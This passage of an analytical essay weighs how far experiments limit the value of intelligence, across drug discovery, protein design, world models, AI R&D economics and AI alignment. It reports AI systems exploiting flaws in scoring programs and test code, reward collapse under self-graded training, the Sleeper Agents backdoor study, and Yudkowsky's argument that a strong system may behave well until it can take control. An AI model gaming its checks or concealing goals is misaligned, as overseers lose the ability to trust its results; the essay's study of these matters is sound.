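Scannell and colleagues' most striking example is antibacterial drugs. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds on infected animals. Around 2000, companies tested about ten million against isolated bacterial targets, yet Scannell and colleagues report that the earlier work was more productive. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the later chemists had to find drugs that their predecessors had missed and that improved on those already on sale. Still, if the number of trials mattered most, it would be hard to explain why the much larger search was less productive.

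Nobody has directly measured the supposed decline in predictive validity. Scannell and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely possible, because the compounds a test rejects never reach patients. Even telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 would take hundreds of compounds with known results in people. Scannell and Singh (2025), in *The predictive validity crisis*, still put the problem at the centre of the industry's difficulties. The arithmetic shows that a small decline could have had a large effect, but not that the decline happened. Stricter regulation and competition from older drugs may account for part of the rising cost.

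### Proteins from the laboratory and from the computer

Protein engineers can choose between the two methods more freely than drug companies, because they can make and test a new protein within weeks. In directed evolution, they start with a protein that already does a little of what they want. They copy its gene with random errors, put the copies into bacteria or yeast, measure what the resulting proteins do, and start the next round with the best one. In 1993 Frances Arnold used this method on an enzyme that normally works in water, and within three rounds made it 256 times as active in an industrial solvent. She later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

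Directed evolution needs no theory of why a change helps, but it can test only variants close to the starting protein. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 variants with a single replacement, which a laboratory can test, but about 16 million with two. If two changes help only in combination, the experimenter will probably never see them together. The method also needs a starting protein that does the job at least slightly, because otherwise there is nothing to select.

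Computational design avoids the need for a starting protein. In one common method, a program generates a shape that should fit the target, a second program chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a third predicts how they will fold. The designer discards every candidate whose predicted shape doesn't match the intended one, and makes only a few of the rest. This is internal search on a model, but the model depends on many earlier trials. AlphaFold, the best-known folding program, was trained on well over a hundred thousand protein structures that experimenters had worked out.

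The success rates of these designs have risen quickly. In 2022, designers of proteins meant to bind to a given target typically tested tens of thousands of candidates per target, and fewer than 1 per cent worked. BindCraft, a program that Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, adjusts a sequence until AlphaFold predicts that it will bind. Between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs bound, depending on the target, and the average over 12 targets was 46 per cent. In a broader set of 3,766 designs, which Max Overath and colleagues pooled from different projects in 2025, the success rate was 11.6 per cent.

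If each design had the same independent chance of success, a laboratory would need to test the following numbers of designs to be 95 per cent sure of getting at least one working protein.

| Share of designs that work | Designs to make and test |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 11.6% | 25 |
| 46% | 5 |

The chances are not independent, though, as results for antibodies show. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported testing up to 20 antibodies designed by its Chai-2 system for each of 52 targets, and 16 per cent of the designs bound to their targets. If the chances were independent, about 97 per cent of the targets should have had at least one success, but only half did. The model evidently suits some targets and not others, and for a target it doesn't suit, another 20 designs may all fail for the same reason. These are the company's own figures, and binding is only the first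 requirement for a medicine.

Enzymes are harder to design than binders, because they have to hold a molecule in exactly the right position and also make it react. Researchers often practise on the Kemp elimination, a simple reaction for which nature has no dedicated enzyme. In 2008 David Baker's laboratory in Seattle made 59 computer designs for it, and eight worked, all weakly. By 2013 another group had put a later design through 17 rounds of directed evolution and reached an efficiency of about 230,000 M⁻¹s⁻¹. In 2025 Sarel Fleishman's group in Israel passed 100,000 M⁻¹s⁻¹ by computational design, without directed evolution.

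Seventeen rounds of trials had thus become largely unnecessary for this reaction. But chemists had studied it for decades, and Fleishman's group could draw on what the evolved enzymes had revealed about how it works. As with the follower drugs, internal search did well once somebody's trials had shown which features matter. For a reaction that nobody has studied, directed evolution may still be the safer choice, provided there is an enzyme with some activity to start from.

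Many laboratories now use one method to make up for the other's weakness. Nathaniel Bennett and colleagues, who published computer-designed antibodies in 2025, used directed evolution afterwards to make them bind more tightly. Jason Yang, Frances Arnold and colleagues put a model inside the evolutionary loop instead. They wanted to change five amino acids in an enzyme, which allowed 3.2 million combinations. The effect of each change depended strongly on the others, so the landscape was rugged. After each round of tests they retrained a statistical model and used it to choose the next batch, including combinations for which its predictions were uncertain. In three rounds they tested about 0.01 per cent of the possibilities and raised the yield of the desired product from 12 to 93 per cent.

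### Practising inside a learned model

Protein designers use a model to choose candidates, but a computer program can also practise inside one. In September 2025 Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind published Dreamer 4, which learned to play the video game Minecraft without practising in the game itself. They first trained a model on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, until it could predict what would appear on the screen after each key press or mouse movement. A second program then practised inside this model, and the researchers rewarded it when the model predicted success. All this practice counts as internal search because the game itself is the outside world for a program that plays Minecraft.

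The researchers then tested the program in the real game, where it had an hour to dig up a diamond. The task takes more than 20,000 actions. The program succeeded in 0.7 per cent of games and was the first to do so without any practice in the game. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29 per cent, so its success rate fell steeply at the later steps. Practice in the model made it better than a version that only imitated the human players. An earlier program, DreamerV3, had found diamonds in every run when it could learn from up to 100 million actions in the game itself.

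Real robots break things and need someone to put objects back, so practice in a model is more valuable for them. In October 2025 Yanjiang Guo, Chelsea Finn and colleagues trained a model called Ctrl-World on recordings of a robot arm. They used it to generate imagined attempts at unfamiliar tasks, kept the successful ones and retrained the robot on them. The physical arm's success rate rose from about 39 to 83 per cent. The recordings covered many rooms and objects, which presumably helped, and the tasks were quite close to what the model had seen.

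A searcher that practises in a model tends to find the model's mistakes, because a mistake that makes failure look like success can score as well as a real solution. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber saw this in 2018, when they trained a program inside a learned copy of a game in which monsters throw fireballs. The program found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the copy from ever throwing any. It survived for about 2,100 time steps in the copy but only about 190 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random. When the researchers made the copy less predictable, the trick stopped working, and the program's survival time fell to about 900 steps in the copy but rose to about 1,100 in the real game.

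The same danger applies to compounds and proteins found by a very large search. The higher a candidate's predicted score, the more likely it is that an error in the model has raised that score. If the correlation between predicted and true quality is 0.5, the top-scoring compound of 100,000 has a predicted score about 4.4 standard deviations above average, but its expected true quality is only 2.2 above. It is still better, on average, than the top-scoring compound of 1,000, but the gap between predicted and true quality has grown from 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations. In Ha and Schmidhuber's game, the errors were not random noise of this kind, so more practice could make the real result worse.

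### Language models with automatic tests

Language models can propose new candidates in almost any field, but many of their proposals are wrong. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, therefore tests every proposal automatically. A person supplies a program to improve and a second program that scores the results. The language model suggests changes to the code, the computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go back to the model as examples for the next round. This is still variation and selection, but the variations are informed guesses rather than the random code changes that Pagel's critics found so implausible.

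One result was a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while applying the method from 1969 takes 49. Another was a rule for assigning work to computers in Google's data centres, which the company says recovers 0.7 per cent of its computing capacity worldwide. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the quality of the model's guesses and the use of earlier tested improvements both mattered. The system did clearly worse when they always gave the model the original program instead of the best ones so far, and also when they used only a smaller language model.

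These tests differ in how much they guarantee. Anyone can check the multiplication method exactly by working through the algebra, so it needs no physical trial. The automatic test for the data centres was a simulation based on past workloads, so Google had to put the rule into use to find out whether the saving was real.

A test with a loophole gives much less protection. Later in 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It often matched the best known answer and sometimes improved on it, but it was very good at finding flaws in the scoring programs, such as a tolerance for rounding errors that let a false solution pass. The team had to tighten the tests and run the search again. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced software that it said made programs for graphics chips 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers found that one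 of these programs was actually about three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that some programs had exploited a flaw in the test code to avoid the check for correct answers.

Without an outside check, the language model has to judge its own work. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4, a leading model at the time, to review its answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Newer models are much better at correcting themselves, but many of them learned to do so from outside checks. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that one of its models' scores on a hard mathematics contest rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent after training in which a program compared its final answers with the known solutions.

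In 2025, Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues tested how far such training can go without the known solutions. They had a model answer each question many times, treated its most common answer as correct, and rewarded it for giving that answer. At first this worked almost as well as training with the true answers, probably because a majority of attempts is more reliable than a single one, just as several quick tests can together replace a slow one. But the majority is more reliable only where the model is usually right. If the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 15 independent attempts is right only 21 per cent of the time, so the training reinforces the wrong answer.

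With longer training, the results collapsed because the model learned to give the same answer to every question, which produced perfect agreement and earned the full reward. The researchers could delay the collapse by stopping early or starting with easier questions, but knowing when to stop requires a set of questions with known answers.

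## What the need for trials implies for the value of intelligence

A program that marks its own answers can drift into error, so even very good internal search needs occasional outside checks. This need doesn't by itself show that more intelligence would add little, though some writers conclude that it does. The checks would also have to take up much of the work, and better thinking would have to be unable to make them fewer or shorter.

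### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made the argument in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He was answering people who expected a "Singularity", a period of extremely rapid progress soon after someone builds a machine smarter than humans. In one scenario he quotes, the machine solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building more advanced ones. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism".

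Kelly's main examples are cancer and ageing. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the literature, because it doesn't contain enough data. Researchers would have to run more experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. But he has no doubt that a very intelligent machine would speed up science. He denies only that the results would be instant, and a century of progress in ten years would be compatible with most of what he says.

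Protein folding supports both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, but it had learned from the results of earlier experiments. No one has yet built the self-assembling machines that were predicted to follow.

In a 2017 article, Kelly also argued that a simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out, and that a complete simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. That is probably right, but a useful simulation doesn't have to be complete. An astronomer can calculate an eclipse decades ahead in less than a second, because most details of the Sun and Moon make no difference to the answer. Cells are harder to simulate because biologists often don't know which details they can leave out, and they need trials to learn that.

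Kelly also claimed in the article that only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially, and that there was no evidence of such growth in its abilities. Later evidence counts against this claim. In 2025 researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the length of the software tasks AI could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is only one measure, and Kelly could still argue that intelligence has no single scale. He ended the article by admitting that he could be wrong.

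In another post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that persistence often matters more than IQ in science, because some people succeed by repeating an experiment until it works. He thinks humans can supply that persistence when machine intelligence becomes a commodity. But persistence is one of the easiest things to get from a machine. Thompson, for example, did other work while his program tested about 250,000 circuits.

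### Doubts about intelligence itself

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He wrote that people gain knowledge by forming explanations and testing them against reality, and that running an algorithm faster is no substitute. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to know everything by thinking, but it leaves open how many tests a better thinker would need, since some explanations are much more worth testing than others.

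François Chollet, an AI researcher, has argued that intelligence brings diminishing returns. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he wrote that what a mind achieves depends heavily on its surroundings and on the knowledge its civilisation has stored. In more recent posts quoted by Asia Times, he describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which brings little improvement once the ball is nearly round. He adds that smart people have not quite reached the limit and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed.

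There are limits to how much a searcher can learn from a trial. A yes-or-no test, for example, can give at most one bit. But a searcher can learn far less than the limit allows, like the researcher who tested a million hypotheses one by one when a few well-chosen tests would have been enough. Chollet therefore needs evidence that people are already close to the limit on the problems that matter, and how close they are probably varies from problem to problem.

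A more radical view is that a lack of material resources limits technology, and a lack of reasoning ability hardly does. On this view, people who happened to experiment in the right direction seem clever in hindsight. Its supporters note that experts in many fields ask for better laboratories and more experiments, while bright graduate students are plentiful and cheap. That is reasonable evidence about the value of one more graduate student, but weaker evidence about the value of a researcher far better than any now alive, whom no laboratory can hire.

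Opponents reply that anyone can already order a protein with a chosen sequence from a company, so people lack only a good theory of proteins to develop many new technologies. The sceptics answer that the theory would have to come from experiments. Both sides then agree that knowledge is missing, and the dispute returns to how many trials it takes to get it.

History gives some evidence that resources are not the only limit. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight with passengers came in 1783. People had lenses at least 2,700 years ago but didn't have microscopes good enough to reveal cells until the seventeenth century. But nobody knows whether a cleverer person would have thought of the balloon sooner or whether more people playing with fire and cloth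 would have been enough.

*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, when by its rough estimate innovation was three or four times as fast as before. It attributes this to governments spending more, training more scientists and bringing them together, and to the scientists working harder. The example shows that research can go much faster while cells and chemicals react at the same speed. It doesn't show that greater intelligence was the cause, because most of these changes were increases in resources and effort. An AI system that could copy itself would make resources and intelligence harder to separate, because its owner could turn computers into additional researchers.

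### How much faster thinking would help

Suppose a share p of a job is thinking, and the thinking becomes k times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is 2.5 times as fast. No car can make it more than three times as fast, because the hour in the shop remains.

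| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 67% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times faster only about doubles the rate of progress. This illustrates Kelly's argument, which is correct as long as the experiments stay the same.

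Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they wouldn't stay the same, because a better thinker can reuse old data, combine tests and find faster ones. If the time spent on trials falls by a factor of m, the formula becomes

1 / ((1 − p)/m + p/k).

If a shopper also halves her time in the shop by planning her route through it, she gets home in 42 minutes. The trip is then 4.3 times as fast, and the maximum speedup rises from three times to six times.

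Reducing the number of trials needed can matter more than speeding up thought. A research project might require one year of thinking and two years of trials that have to follow one another. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the project still takes about two years. If better thinking also makes nine in ten of the trials unnecessary, the project takes about ten weeks.

The value of m varies widely between problems. It is 1 for the lock that gives no sign until it opens, since the locksmith can't save any trials by thinking. It was about 1.3 for the cook who reached the best recipe in six bakings instead of eight, and 25,000 for the researcher whose balanced tests cut about 500,000 trials to 20. Knowing that a problem needs trials is therefore not enough to infer the value of intelligence.

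Fewer trials don't always mean an earlier answer, either. Those 20 tests have to run one after another, because each depends on the result of the last. With a million laboratories, she could test every hypothesis at once and finish in the time one test takes. Equipment can substitute for intelligence when time is short, but at enormous expense. Neither intelligence nor equipment helps much when one trial takes decades, as a test of whether a drug extends human life might. Researchers would then need a faster stand-in, such as a blood measurement that predicts lifespan, and would have to ask how well it predicts, as Scannell and Bosley do.

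### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes an economic view and suggests asking what becomes scarce when intelligence is abundant. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from more pilots. The limits he lists for intelligence are the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, restrictions that people impose, and the laws of physics. He expects most of these to hold intelligence back at first but to matter less as intelligence is used to find ways around them, for example through better experimental methods.

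Amodei, whose company sells AI systems, imagines millions of copies of a system that thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His informed guess is that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Progress would be about ten times as fast, which is well above what Kelly's readers might expect, though still much smaller than the increase in thinking.

The economist Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models Amodei's question mathematically. It treats research as many tasks, in which the ones that go badly hold back the rest. In its main example, a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour inputs. If those became infinitely good at their present tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the delay would make research 1.5 times as fast, and spending the saved money on the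 remaining tasks would give another factor of 1.5. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, and telescopes, buildings and the like do the rest, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

The gains become much larger when AI takes over work that people now do. Infinitely intelligent AI would make progress four times as fast if it took over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times as fast if it took over nine-tenths. Jones calculates that AI would have to take over about half of them before it could speed up progress tenfold, however intelligent it was. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction between AI that does the same work with less computing and AI that can do more kinds of work.

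These numbers depend on how strongly a weak task holds back the others. Jones relies on earlier estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but those came from differences between the people on research teams, and machines may behave differently. He also points out that in economics, his own field, a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much.

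### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists measure the strength of such bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If thinking becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that spends its money efficiently will raise its ratio of thinking to experiments by about σ per cent. The lower σ is, the less one can make up for a shortage of the other, and the more the two have to grow together.

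A standard formula shows how much depends on it. Let L be the amount of thinking and K the amount of experimentation, each equal to 1 today, and let r = (σ − 1)/σ. Research output is then

F = (0.7 Lʳ + 0.3 Kʳ)^(1/r),

which becomes L^0.7 × K^0.3 when σ is 1. The weight of 0.7 comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which takes it from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. The table shows what happens to output when thinking increases and experiments don't.

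| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as much thinking | 1,000 times as much | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 126 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 6.6 | about 560 | No limit |

The row for 0.5 is Amdahl's law again, with p = 0.7. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a value of 1, which is one reason it expects very rapid progress. It also argues that if new ideas take a few years to produce results, the acceleration will start later but still happen. With the same spending figures but a value of 0.5, output would rise no more than about threefold.

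The best-known attempt to measure σ for AI research is Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Experiments in this field consist mostly of training AI models, so computing power is the scarce resource. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Whitfill and Wu looked at how much more computing per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used in response.

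Their two estimates of σ conflict. When they measured computing power itself, σ was 2.58, which would mean that thinking can replace experiments fairly easily. When they measured how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ because the largest models grew so fast that a full-sized experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper.

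The data can't show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing as training did. This assumption could distort both results if the true ratio changed over the years, but not if it was constant at some other value.

Whether researchers need full-sized experiments depends on how well small ones predict large ones, which may depend on the researchers' intelligence. Whitfill and Wu include the predictive power of small experiments in their model but treat it as fixed. If more intelligent researchers could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size as others learn from a full-sized one, the same computers could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. This is a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's reply, and no estimate yet shows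 how far it holds.

### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Whitfill, Wu and seven other economists have since asked whether better AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating, even if companies add no more staff or computers (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). They regard the evidence on substitution as inconclusive and try to measure the whole feedback loop between AI and AI research instead.

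Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, by about seven points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points would have to roughly triple the effective research effort, or add about 15 per cent per point. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since programs that write code by themselves appeared. At that rate, seven points don't quite double the effort, so each round of improvement would be smaller than the last.

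They stress that the estimate is rough. It rests on what engineers say about their own productivity, and AI companies publish almost nothing about how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. There are also signs that the gain per point is rising. Two members of the team write in METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

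Cunningham and colleagues also consider that the acceleration might stay narrow. AI might become very good at work that improves AI, where a computer can often check the result, but improve more slowly at other jobs. Even within AI research, some gains would run out. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

### Mathematics and open-ended research

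If trials in the outside world are the main obstacle, AI should improve fastest in fields that don't require them. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a computer can check each step of a proof. When the research institute Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best program solved about 5 per cent. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set in September 2026. The following month, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors.

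This is strong evidence that more thinking can bring large gains when checking takes few resources. It weakens the general claim that more intelligence would add little. It doesn't refute Kelly's argument, because his examples were cells and particles.

The results in open-ended research are weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A second AI model did similarly on one of the questions. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that writing and running the experiments was no longer the hard part. Deciding which experiments were worth running, or what the results showed, may have been harder.

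A contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives a more exact measure. METR used it to compare people with AI, according to The Decoder. Human contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, an average gain of about 4 per cent per step. Each 1 per cent took them roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the version that held the record in March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small improvements. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people need $2,500 per percentage point, so they would have gained about 4 per cent for the same money. The comparison could therefore have shown a dramatic result only if the AI had been far better than people.

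How useful AI models look also depends on the starting point. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but so far reaches only the low-hanging fruit. The contest had already produced 82 improvements, so few easy ones were left. The same models might have looked much more useful on a program that nobody had yet tried to speed up.

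### Practice in the real world

People also learn from trials outside research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the outside world limits how fast people can develop and adopt useful applications of AI. Self-driving cars are one of their examples. Engineers need experience on real roads to make the cars safe, but they can't put many on the road until the cars are fairly safe, so each round of learning is slow.

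Evidence since then partly supports them. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Much of that period came before AI could carry out long tasks by itself. Slow adoption also has causes other than the need for trials, such as regulation and habit, so the survey is weak evidence about what an intelligent searcher could work out without trials.

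Tom Reed takes the argument further in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He thinks AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that practice material for most jobs doesn't exist. Programmers have left behind a vast amount of code, but for most other work there is only writing about the work. He compares learning from that writing to learning chess from commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example wouldn't solve this, because there are no examples to learn from.

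Reed doubts that simulation could fill the gap. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He reports that on one widely used programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the AI solutions that automatic graders accepted. An AI that used such tests to improve itself might only appear to improve. He also cites Hayek's point that some of the missing data don't exist until a market produces them. As an example from his own experience, he describes a twelve-hour board game for which he prepares for weeks, though his plans prove useless within about five minutes.

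Reed describes some of this as a guess, and his argument depends on how far skill at one task carries over to another. An experienced manager who joins a new industry, for example, can still use some of what they learned in the old one. Reed also expects very capable AI to arrive eventually, once companies have used AI across the economy and collected the results. Collecting them may not take long if millions of people use a system every day. His argument therefore predicts that progress will depend on use, but not that it will be slow.

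### When a failed trial could be fatal

Some researchers think that work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, must rely on experiments, as in other sciences. They argue that people who only theorise tend to split into rival schools that never settle their disagreements, because each step of an argument can go wrong and nothing corrects it. Practical work can also succeed before there is a theory to explain it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was working in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of such engines until 1824.

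Yudkowsky objects that this way of learning requires survivors. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that researchers must succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Boiler explosions killed people too, but others survived to study the wreckage. The AI case resembles the gambler's risk of ruin, where one loss ends all later bets.

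Those who favour experiments answer that researchers can run them on weaker systems. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment harmed nobody, and few people would have been sure of the result beforehand.

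Yudkowsky doubts that such results carry over to a system that could take control. A weak system has no opportunity to do so, and a strong one may behave well until it has the opportunity. Suppose ten relevant things change between the last safe test and the first dangerous system, and researchers have a 90 per cent chance of anticipating each. If the chances are independent, they have only about a 35 per cent chance of anticipating all ten. Some of the changes they miss might be harmless, but nobody knows how many.

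Careful thought has not been a reliable substitute for trials in other fields where repair is impossible. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software gave results in imperial units and another team's expected metric ones. Yudkowsky's confidence in what an ideal reasoner could deduce doesn't extend to present-day engineers, and he and Soares call for an international halt to developing more powerful AI.

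How well people can learn to handle dangerous AI through trial and error depends on how abruptly the danger appears. If AI becomes more capable in small steps, each system is a fairly good test of the next, and a failure may do damage that people can survive and learn from. If one step takes a system from harmless to unstoppable, the earlier tests could all succeed without giving any warning.
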